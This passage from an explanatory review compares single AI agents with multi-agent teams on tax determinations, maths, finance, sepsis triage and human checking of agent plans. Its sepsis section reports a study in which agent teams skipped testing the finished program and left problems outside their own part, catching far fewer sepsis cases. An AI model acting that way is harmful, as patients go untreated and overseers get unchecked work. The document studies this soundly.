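Here I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality means that an ideal reader of the full case would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Tran and Kiela add that real models are not ideal readers. If a long or cluttered context makes a single agent overlook something, dividing the work can give better results by filtering the context. In their experiments on questions that require several facts, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

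The exception may apply to the tax pilot, since the wide agents often got a decision wrong even though they had all the information they needed.

### Where the errors moved

Because the rule engine knew the right answer to every subtask, Santos could identify the earliest wrong step in each failed run:

| Arrangement | Jurisdiction | Rate | Reverse charge | Failed runs (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
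| Standalone agent | 30 | 0 | 19 | 49 |
| One worker | 23 | 0 | 33 | 56 |
| Two workers | 0 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Three workers | 7 | 10 | 17 | 34 |
| Five workers | 6 | 1 | 39 | 46 |

The first error in a run was never in the classification or the exemption check. A single agent handling the whole case often chose the wrong country. This error became rare or disappeared when a worker handled at most the classification and the jurisdiction. With five workers, 39 of the 46 failures occurred at the reverse-charge decision. Santos concludes that fragmentation "relocates rather than removes error", because the last worker has to reconcile records it did not write.

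A run that fails at jurisdiction cannot also be counted under reverse charge, the last step. It is therefore fairer to measure the last step's failure rate only among runs that reached it without a mistake. That rate was 20 per cent with five workers (39 of 193 runs) and 19 per cent with one worker (33 of 177). The five-worker split fixed most of the one-worker arrangement's jurisdiction errors but left the last step about as unreliable. The rate was about 10 per cent with two or three workers and 11 per cent with the standalone agent.

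The reason the middle arrangements did better at the end is less clear. In both, one worker looks up the rate, checks the exemption and then makes the reverse-charge decision, so it has the reasons for two of its inputs in the same context. This would explain the advantage over five workers, but not the advantage over one worker handling everything. Santos's explanation for the latter is that too many rules in one prompt interfere with each other. Santos had named both effects as possibilities beforehand, without predicting which would be stronger, and the pilot did not test either on its own.

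A designer might avoid most of these errors without finding the ideal number of agents. In Santos's simplified rules, the last decision follows a fixed order. An exempt item carries no tax. Otherwise, the reverse charge applies if its conditions hold, and if they don't, the supplier charges the normal rate. An ordinary program could apply these rules to the earlier records without reasoning errors. Somov and colleagues found that handing a completed form to an external tool largely removed mismatches between the form and the decision. Santos kept the rule engine out of the agents' work in order to study the agents, so the pilot doesn't show how much this step would have helped.

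### Solving every step of a mathematics problem

Failures in combining results also occur in mathematics. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied problems that a model could not solve even though it could solve the steps. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, broke each problem into milestones, intermediate results whose answers a program can check. The last step, which combines the milestones into the final answer, was hidden because it would have revealed the answer.

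Six models, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, then attempted 354 problems under several conditions:

1. Each milestone on its own.
2. The whole problem without help.
3. The whole problem with the list of milestones.
4. The whole problem with the milestones and all their correct answers.

Each model had eight attempts in each condition, and one success was enough to count as solving the task. In 33 to 48 per cent of the problems, depending on the model, it solved every milestone separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given all the milestone answers. Wang and colleagues call this the composition gap. For every model, it was the most common of the five kinds of failure they distinguished.

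These percentages overstate the problem in two ways. The researchers picked the problems because one model had failed them while solving all their milestones, so the figures don't show how common the gap is in general. Also, a language model that reviewed the failures flagged about a quarter of them as grading or formatting errors. Without these, the gap covered 24 to 37 per cent of the problems.

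A closer look reduced it further. The researchers took 18 failures of one model that they had judged genuine and gave them, with every milestone answer, to another model, Qwen3-8B, which solved 16 of them at least once. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers. Some lists of milestones also left out a step that connected the others, which is an error in dividing the task rather than in solving it. But some failures remained. In one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem eight times when given both answers. Another model solved it from the same material in six of eight attempts.

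Wang and colleagues also tried milestones four times finer on 33 problems. On 85 per cent of them, gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, had the same outcome with the finer list as with the coarser one. In this test, using smaller steps made little difference to how well the model combined them.

Good milestones helped. On a standard set of competition problems that the model had failed at first, a list of the right milestones raised the success rate per attempt from 10.0 to 37.9 per cent, while a generic list or one for a different problem left it below 10 per cent. In a small trial on ten programming tasks, the success rate was 6.5 per cent without help, 41.2 per cent with the list and 88.8 per cent with working code for the parts. Parts may fit together more easily when each is a function with defined inputs and outputs. The tax records also have a fixed format, but a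 worker still has to interpret them.

### Wrong determinations that passed every check

The orchestrator checked whether each record had the right format and all required fields, whether it cited a rule, and whether the decision agreed with that rule. Of the 1,000 runs in the main experiment, 994 passed every check, but 213 of those were wrong. In total, 219 runs were wrong, and the error rate in each arrangement was between 17 and 28 per cent.

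For example, suppose the jurisdiction worker handling the German firm's invoice mistakes the French company for a private customer. It cites the rule for private customers and picks Germany. The rate worker correctly finds that Germany charges 19 per cent. The last worker correctly concludes that the supplier owes the tax and puts €1,900 on the bill. Every record follows from the one before and cites a real rule, so a reviewer who checked only whether the steps agree would approve the determination. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to go back to the invoice and see that the customer has a VAT number.

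An accountant reviewing these records at work would not have the rule engine's answers, and a firm that had them for every invoice would not need the agents. The pilot had no human reviewers.

### Failed calls and a false record

Santos also deliberately introduced three kinds of fault. In the timeout test, the worker assigned one subtask did not answer on its first attempt. In the outage test, the tax-rate lookup tool failed once in eight of the 40 cases. In the last test, Santos replaced one correct-looking record with a false one that had the right format but cited a real rule that did not apply. One such record, for a domestic sale, listed the customer as owing the tax under the rule for cross-border trade.

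| Arrangement | Undisturbed | Timeout | Outage | False record | Change with false record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone agent | 75.5% | 73.5% | 78.0% | 56.0% | −19.5 points |
| One worker | 72.0% | 88.0% | 70.5% | 40.5% | −31.5 points |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 81.0% | 84.0% | 34.5% | −48.5 points |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 34.5% | −48.5 points |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 77.5% | 81.0% | 31.0% | −46.0 points |

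Timeouts and outages did no measurable harm because the system could detect that something was missing and retry. A false record reduced accuracy in every configuration and reversed the ranking from the main experiment. The configurations with two and three workers lost the most accuracy, but the one with five workers had the lowest accuracy.

The standalone agent lost less partly because of the test method. It had already written its other records when the false one was inserted, whereas later workers in the divided arrangements used the false record as input. Comparing the four orchestrated arrangements is fairer. Among them, the loss grew from 31.5 points with one worker to between 46 and 48.5 points with several.

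In the divided arrangements, the system replaced the false record in about 78 per cent of cases, but most of the determinations were still wrong. Santos explains that the replacement could also be wrong, and that later workers had sometimes already used the false record. The replacement rate is hard to reconcile with the study's statement that the false records passed the checks "essentially unimpeded", because something must have prompted the replacements. In nine of the 40 cases, the false record was the reverse-charge decision, and no worker came after it to notice the error.

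Experiments with other tasks show the same contrast between obvious faults and faults that look normal. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a chain of calculations. When a tool failed, the agents always recovered by doing the calculation themselves. They never recovered from a polluted context, conflicting results from other agents or an instruction that made them act too early, and retrying reproduced the error. When the researchers presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager, recovery from tool failures fell to 70 per cent, and the agents still never recovered from the other three faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly built into the test, since a wrong number early in a chain of sums necessarily makes the later ones wrong.

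A false figure can also become harder to recognise as agents pass it on. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next agent uses this figure to calculate a yearly rise of 8.3 per cent, and readers of that percentage no longer see the false figure. In the paper's four-agent pipeline, the chance that a false statement escaped detection rose from 24.6 per cent to 89.3 per cent by the last handoff.

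### Showing the original case again

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy of letting later agents see the original problem in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They divided arithmetic word problems into four stages, with each agent seeing only the previous agent's output, and put a wrong result into the first stage. Four small models with their reasoning mode switched off kept between 23 and 67 per cent of their usual accuracy. When all the later stages also received the original problem, the models kept between 69 and 96 per cent. Most of the gain came from showing the problem to the stage right after the error. Blanking out the problem's words while keeping its length removed the benefit, so the recovery depended on the content and not on a longer prompt.

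In the tax pilot, the later workers are similar to the agents that saw only their predecessor's output. With five workers, the one that looks up the rate receives the jurisdiction record but not the buyer's and seller's countries. If the record names the wrong country, this worker has no original data to correct it with.

Bu and colleagues also found that, even without inserted faults, their strict pipeline did worse than a single direct question on three of the four models. Qwen3-14B scored 57 per cent with the pipeline and 83 per cent with the direct question. A version that showed the original problem at every later stage roughly matched the direct question on three models, but only because each stage could then solve the problem again by itself.

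Giving every agent the original file again would remove the isolation that made factored decomposition less vulnerable to a user's misleading remark. In the loan example, an agent with the original file could notice the missing contract end date, but it could also see the postcode.

One compromise would be to keep the working agents isolated and give the file only to an inspector that compares their records with it. Bu and colleagues found that an inspector that could see the original problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points more than one that could not. On two of the models, the inspector without the problem changed no results. But they inserted only one kind of error and did not test whether the inspector let in information that the isolation was supposed to keep out.

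## The same tasks given to one agent and to teams

Santos varied the number of agents on one kind of task, whereas *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave the same tasks from six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to a single agent and to four kinds of team. The best team scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent on financial analysis, and the worst scored 70 per cent lower on a planning task.

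### One agent and four kinds of team

Every team had three working agents:

- In the independent team, the three work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In the centralised team, an orchestrator, itself an agent, hands out work, reads the results and can order up to five rounds before it writes the answer.
- In the decentralised team, the three debate over several rounds until they reach a consensus, with nobody in charge.
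- The hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers exchange some messages directly.

The study used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The April 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the systems at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

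The teams still did more work per task than the single agent, which took about 7 turns, compared with 28 for the centralised team and 44 for the hybrid team. Per token, the single agent completed roughly three times as many tasks as the centralised team. Some of a team's gain may therefore come from extra computing, a possibility Santos could not rule out for the tax agents.

### Gains in finance, losses in crafting

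The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change with the best and worst teams. On the finance questions, for example, the centralised team scored 63.1 per cent, which is 28 points, or 80.8 per cent, more than the single agent.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
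| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The finance benchmark has 50 questions of the kind an entry-level analyst handles, most of which would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. A single agent typically searched the news, opened a company filing and then followed one lead after another without researching broadly enough. In a centralised team, one worker read the news and regulatory developments, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations. No worker had to wait for another's result, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

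Crafting leaves little work to divide among agents because each action depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafted the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and all the agents could already see the inventory, so only the third did anything useful, and the team used its budget on messages.

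Kim and colleagues conclude that sequential dependence matters more than task complexity. On their complexity scale from 0 to 1, the finance questions (0.41) and the crafting tasks (0.42) score almost the same despite their opposite results. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they calibrated the scale partly on how well teams had done. The traces are more convincing, although the crafting example shows pointless division of work as much as sequential dependence.

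They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores about 45 per cent, because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. On bug fixing and command-line jobs, the rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would raise or lower the score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But it fits the finance results poorly. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5 per cent alone, just above the threshold, and 79 per cent in the centralised team. (Elsewhere the researchers give the solo score as 39 per cent.) The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

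The study scored only the answers, so its results don't measure explainability. The centralised finance team does produce separate findings on news, filings and operations, which an analyst might find easier to review than one long search.

### Separating division from checking

The independent team has no one to assign parts or check results, so its score shows what three agents achieve just by working in parallel. On the finance questions it scored about 55 per cent, compared with 35 for one agent and 63 for the centralised team. About 20 of the centralised team's 28-point gain over one agent therefore required no communication, and the orchestrator added the other 8.

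On the other tasks, working side by side often lowered scores, by 40 points on the crafting tasks. Adding an orchestrator helped more consistently. The centralised team beat the independent one by 6 to 11 points on five of the six benchmarks and lost to it by 7 on command-line jobs. However, an orchestrator both divides the work and checks it, and the centralised team took more than twice as many turns as the independent one. Separating these effects would require a team whose orchestrator assigns parts but does no checking.

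In the three kinds of team whose agents communicate, the rate of factual errors was on average 22.7 per cent lower than for a single agent, which the researchers attribute to checking. The largest reduction, 31.4 per cent, was on the finance questions, where answers contain figures that another agent can check. These reductions are relative, so a 31.4 per cent reduction would lower an error rate of 30 per cent to about 21 per cent. Independent agents corrected no errors, and their error rate was 4.6 per cent higher than the single agent's.

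The largest improvement was in omissions, where an agent fails to use a fact that the task has established. Single agents made this error in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, centralised teams in 8 per cent and independent teams in 24 per cent. Three agents reading in parallel evidently did not prevent omissions unless something combined their findings. Calculation errors fell much less, from 21–24 per cent with single agents to 18 per cent in centralised teams, and rose to 26 per cent in hybrid teams.

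In the same study, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and in their statistical model it did not explain performance once they accounted for the other measures of coordination.

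### Tests on newer models

Kim and colleagues also tested three later models on web research. Going from one agent to the best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45 to 48 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34 to 48. This agrees with the 45 per cent rule, since the models that were weaker alone gained the most. Gemini 3 Flash also did the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, scoring 80 and 60 per cent alone, and no team beat it on either. The researchers' full equation did worse than the rule. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best on web research for all three models, but a centralised or decentralised team did best each time.

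In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another model playing the customer. They compared one agent with a centralised team in which the orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations with six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, no team did better than the single agent under the main set-up, and the teams were 28 points worse on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the teams did 13 and 22 points worse.

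The team's orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its write orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi had built a fix but did not run it in the full experiment. The size of the loss therefore reflects this particular team as much as teams in general. Still, such a handicap is an ordinary consequence of dividing work, because the agent that plans is no longer the agent that knows the tools. In a separate study of programming, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, two agents sharing the work also did worse than one.

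These later models were mostly small, and none was among the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model might search widely enough on its own that it no longer needs a team for the finance questions.

### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

A long job fills a single agent's context, and many models make more mistakes as it fills. Dividing the job gives each agent a fresh context but forces it to rely on a summary that may omit something. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) puts both problems into one model, which predicts how long a job has to be before dividing it helps.

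Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. To make the costs of successive steps add up, the model uses the negative logarithm of each step's chance of success, which for small values is nearly the same as the chance of failure. With *c* tokens in the context, this cost is

0.002 + 0.000005·c

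The numbers are illustrative. The comparison works as follows:

1. At transaction *t*, the single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context, so its cost is 0.007 + 0.002t. Its failure rate is about 1 per cent at the first transaction, 5 per cent at the 22nd and 19 per cent at the 100th.
2. Suppose a new agent takes over after every transaction, starting from a 300-token summary. It always has 1,700 tokens in its context, which costs 0.0105.
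3. Each handoff loses information, which costs another 0.02. Every transaction after the first therefore costs 0.0305.
4. The single agent's cost passes 0.0305 at the 12th transaction. It takes until the 22nd for the savings to make up for the earlier handoffs.

The same assumptions give the chance that every transaction comes out right. The last column gives each agent five transactions before it hands over.

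| Transactions | One agent | New agent for each | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

For a long ledger, giving each agent one transaction is better than giving one agent all of them, but a middle size is better still. The best number of transactions per agent is roughly √(2h/a), where *h* is the reliability lost in a handoff and *a* is how much the single agent's loss grows with each transaction. Here it is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. When a handoff loses nothing, as when MAKER passes on the complete position of the disks, one step per agent is best. If a model's accuracy did not depend on the length of its context, one agent would do at least as well as any chain at every length. Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents depends on this condition.

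The model may also explain the earlier results. Crafting a wall takes so little context that dividing the task saves almost none and adds handoffs. Finance questions can involve a lot of reading, and workers who read different sources need to pass on only their conclusions.

Anchan and Sen tested the theory on the small model gpt-oss-20b, with ledgers in which some entries referred to earlier ones only by an identification number. They measured how its error rate grew with context and how much a handoff cost, and from these predicted that division into groups of five would start to win at 10 transactions. The final balance was right as follows, with 100 ledgers at each length:

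| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The numerical predictions were for a different measure, which excluded percentage fees and required every remaining transaction to change the balance by the right amount and every handoff note to pass the balance on unchanged. On that measure, the predicted success rates were within 9 percentage points of the observed ones. All three ledger lengths were beyond the predicted crossover, so the test confirms which system does better on long ledgers but not the length at which its advantage begins. The researchers also finalized the details of the analysis after the runs were complete. A chain that gets one ledger in ten right is too unreliable for an accountant to use, even if it does better than the alternative.

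How much a long context hurts depends on the task. In a separate trial, the same model solved short arithmetic problems that followed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got the number wrong about as often with the text as without it (6 per cent against 5.5 per cent), but it left out the required answer line in 25.5 per cent of replies with the text and in none without it. A designer who measured only arithmetic errors would see no reason to divide the task.

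Jwalapuram and colleagues, as summarised by Anchan and Sen, found a large gain from dividing a financial task in which investors' transactions are buried in long tables of prices. Each investor's transactions depend on one another but not on those of other investors. A system designed by experts gave each investor separate agents for extracting and calculating, and raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. It cost about 16 per cent more than answering several times and taking the most common answer. Frameworks that chose their own division gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much. For the older GPT-4o, the expert design made almost no difference (22.1 against 22.6), as one would expect if the model fails even on a short piece. The expert system also used a fixed program to coordinate the agents, so some of the gain may not come from dividing the work.

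### Who tests the finished system?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on the same programming job. In the team, a project manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents, each responsible for one part. The study used five Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4.1 to the much stronger Mythos Preview.

In one task, the agents wrote a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents had to choose between staying within the budget, which meant missing at least half the cases, and exceeding it to reach the 95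 per cent target.

Teams mostly sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with the two weaker models. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone on a task gave little indication of how a team of the same model would behave.

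Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient records, so they found fewer of the missed cases. When they saw a problem, they more often left it alone because it lay outside their own part. Across the five models, the single agent's catch rate was 24 points higher than the team's, and only about 4 points of this gap remained once the researchers accounted for testing, discovering and attempted fixes. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so the calculation does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. A language model also identified the behaviours from the transcripts, and it knew how each program had turned out, which may have biased its judgements.

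Ordinary checking did not reliably help. The researchers tried a reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. They also tried telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for making sure the finished program was safe and was allowed to change anyone's code. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average. When the manager also wrote a safety document before dividing the work, the gain was 32 points and more consistent across models.

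For a lending system, this suggests putting one agent in charge of running the complete process on past applications, in addition to any checks on the separate findings. The evidence for the safety lead is weaker outside the sepsis job. On the news recommender, naming a lead had no clear effect by itself, but combined with the document it closed about two-thirds of the gap. The sepsis result also concerns the team's priorities more than its skill. The two goals conflicted, so catching more patients generally meant treating more people and spending more. The lead may therefore have made the team more cautious without making it better at recognising who was ill.

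## People checking step-by-step plans

In most experiments so far, programs or the researchers checked the agents' work. A bank or tax office that relies on readable steps usually leaves this to an employee. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He and colleagues tested how well people do it by having 248 participants work with an agent that wrote a numbered plan for an everyday task and then carried it out step by step. The participants trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones.

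### Six jobs and three faulty plans

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in a simulation, so no real money moved. Its tasks were trading currency, repaying a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

The researchers varied two things independently. About half of the participants could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. About half could intervene in the execution. They saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, comment on it so that the agent tried again, or enter a different action themselves. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people, who could edit the plan, intervene in the execution, do both, or do neither.

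The plans for the currency, card and repair jobs had faults that were easy to overlook. The currency customer wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both trades under one main step. The agent turns each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The card customer identified the card by its last five digits, but the plan had no step for looking up the full number. The repair plan ended with a step that matched none of the agent's tools, and in the published run the agent sent the repair request twice.

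Participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5 and treated only a 5 as sound. A participant scored 1 for trusting a sound plan or distrusting an unsound one, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the group's calibrated trust. The researchers scored trust in the execution the same way, based on whether the result was correct.

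The table gives the range of calibrated trust in the plan across the four groups and how often each group reached the right result.

| Job | Original plan | Calibrated trust in plan | Right result, no involvement | Editing only | Intervening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | Flawed | 0.11–0.27 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Card repayment | Flawed | 0.11–0.21 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
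| Television repair | Flawed | 0.03–0.10 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 0.80–0.97 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 0.82–0.90 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 0.75–0.85 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 0.50–0.51 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

### Plans that read well

Someone who trusted all six original plans would have scored exactly 0.50, because three of them were sound, and the groups scored very close to that. In the two groups that could not edit, everyone judged the same plans, so the scores convert directly into trust rates. These participants trusted flawed and sound plans equally often, 87 per cent of the time. He and colleagues attribute this to the plans seeming plausible, as they had a clear structure and covered most of what the customer had asked for. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

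The scoring somewhat understates how well people judged the plans. The card plan had a fault, but the task still succeeded in 66 to 78 per cent of runs, so many people who lost a point for trusting it were right about the outcome. Overall, plans rated 3 or 4 led to a correct result 59 per cent of the time, not far below the 67 per cent for plans rated 5. The trip plan earned full marks, but the agent usually then chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

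The currency job is the clearest test because the original plan never worked, yet between 80 and 89 per cent of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it. The fault was unusual because nothing in the plan was false. Readers could spot it only by remembering a rule from the tutorial about how the agent converts steps into actions, so even an expert in foreign exchange might have missed it.

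People noticed more problems once they saw what the agent had done. In the group with no involvement, 11 per cent distrusted the currency plan, but 48 per cent distrusted its execution. The omission was easier to see in the list of actions, which contained only one of the two trades mentioned in the plan. Still, about half the group accepted the result, and more than half accepted a wrong itinerary in the trip task.

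### Noticing without being able to repair

Editing helped with the currency trades, where some participants split the overloaded step. But it also made correct plans worse. The average rating of the alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in the group that could only edit, and the success rate fell from 95 to 75 per cent. Across all jobs, the average plan rating was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 or 3.7 with it.

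Intervening made a clear difference only in the trip task. The agent had to pick one of several itineraries, and people could reject its choice after comparing it with the request. Intervening raised the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent among people who could not edit the plan and from 3 to 22 per cent among those who could, but more than three quarters of the trips were still wrong.

On the currency task, intervening without editing the plan did not correct anyone's result, although 44 per cent of that group distrusted the result. This was because the study did not let participants return to the plan or add an action once execution began, so a participant who noticed a missing trade could not add it. The loan officer who cannot send a finding back has the same problem.

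Editing also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and intervening raised effort. People with no involvement were the most confident. Full involvement raised the average success rate by two points, which was not significant. The researchers suggest having the agent simulate the whole job first, so that the person can inspect the plan together with its results before deciding where to step in.

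The participants were crowd workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 192 German-speaking users reported that they often verify answers that matter to them and mostly accept answers to everyday questions without checking. With nothing real at stake, the participants may have treated a currency trade like an everyday question. A stronger model would make fewer such mistakes in its plans, but the remaining ones might be harder to notice.

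The three flawed plans were for the three jobs that people in a pilot had rated riskiest, so the effect of the flaws cannot be separated from the effect of the risk. The risk probably does not explain the low scores, because worry about money should make people more suspicious, and suspicion was the right response to those plans.

### Do visible steps help people catch errors?

Every group in that study saw the plan, so the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, made that comparison with 233 people, who judged ten claims using excerpts from Wikipedia. Participants gave their own verdict, then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their minds. The system split each claim into three smaller facts, checked each one and combined the answers, so its steps determined its verdict.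 It was wrong about three of the ten claims.

| What participants did | Correct final answers | Agreement with the system | Kept a right answer when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the system's verdict | 71% | 80% | 73% |
| Also saw its three steps and answers | 67% | 83% | 47% |
| Also checked the three facts themselves first | 66% | 75% | 65% |
| Also rated how useful each document was | 62% | 72% | 46% |

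Showing the steps made people less accurate and more willing to change a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers call the rise in agreement significant, but they report no difference between the first two groups in their pairwise comparisons. On all three claims the system got wrong, people who saw the steps did worse than people who saw only the verdict.

Checking the small facts first restored some of people's independence from the system. On a claim about a moth's habitat and wing length, the share who rejected the system's wrong verdict rose from 9 to 26 per cent. But checking also made people too strict elsewhere. The system correctly judged a claim about a Wampanoag chief's war service to be true, although the documents could not confirm one of its three facts. Accuracy on this claim was 80 per cent among people who saw only the verdict and 50 per cent among those who had checked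 the facts one by one. A loan officer who reviews findings separately might likewise turn down a good application over one missing payslip.

Among people who checked the facts themselves, the half who judged those facts more accurately got 70 per cent of the claims right, and the other half got 58 per cent. The researchers formed these halves afterwards, so the difference may only show that some people are better at fact-checking. Even the more accurate half did no better than people who saw only a verdict.

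*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports similar results from a series of experiments with a much simpler kind of model. In these experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a formula that added fixed amounts for features such as floor area and bathrooms. Some saw the formula, and others saw only its prediction. The predictions were identical, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

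People who saw a two-feature formula for apartment prices were the best at predicting its output. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see how the formula worked corrected that price less than people who could not. The researchers suspect information overload was the reason.

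A visible formula is a completely faithful explanation because it is the whole calculation, and the three-step fact-checker's written steps were nearly as faithful. In both cases, readers still caught fewer mistakes than people who saw only the answer. Much of the difficulty of checking would therefore remain even if written reasoning were always faithful.

### Feeling in control

The most favourable evidence for visible steps is about how people feel about the work. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) had 18 experienced data analysts use three tools built on GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline solved a whole task at once and took further instructions by chat. The second tool stopped after each step and showed its assumptions and code, which the analyst could edit. The third showed assumptions,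 a plan and code for the whole task, and the analyst could edit these too.

The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong at first. For example, when asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, it overlooked Nivea's sub-brands. The analysts knew they were responsible for finding such mistakes. They reported more control with the two tools that split the task, and found it easier to verify the results and to step in when something went wrong.

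The analysts' performance did not differ measurably between the tools. In 31 of 108 attempts, an analyst declared the task finished while an error remained, and the experimenter had to give a hint. This happened 13 times with the baseline, 10 times with the editable plan and 8 times with the step-by-step tool. The trend favours smaller steps, but with only 18 people, this difference could easily be due to chance. Unlike the baseline, the tools that split the task also let analysts edit code and ask side questions, which may partly explain their better ratings. One analyst felt less need to validate the final result after inspecting each step, which is a sensible way to save time only if the inspections were good.

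Employees who check a newer agent show the same gap between confidence and accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent operates a web browser and records its steps with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for children and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

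In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries. They identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52 per cent with a short text that cited its sources, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Different summaries came with different questions, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' written explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

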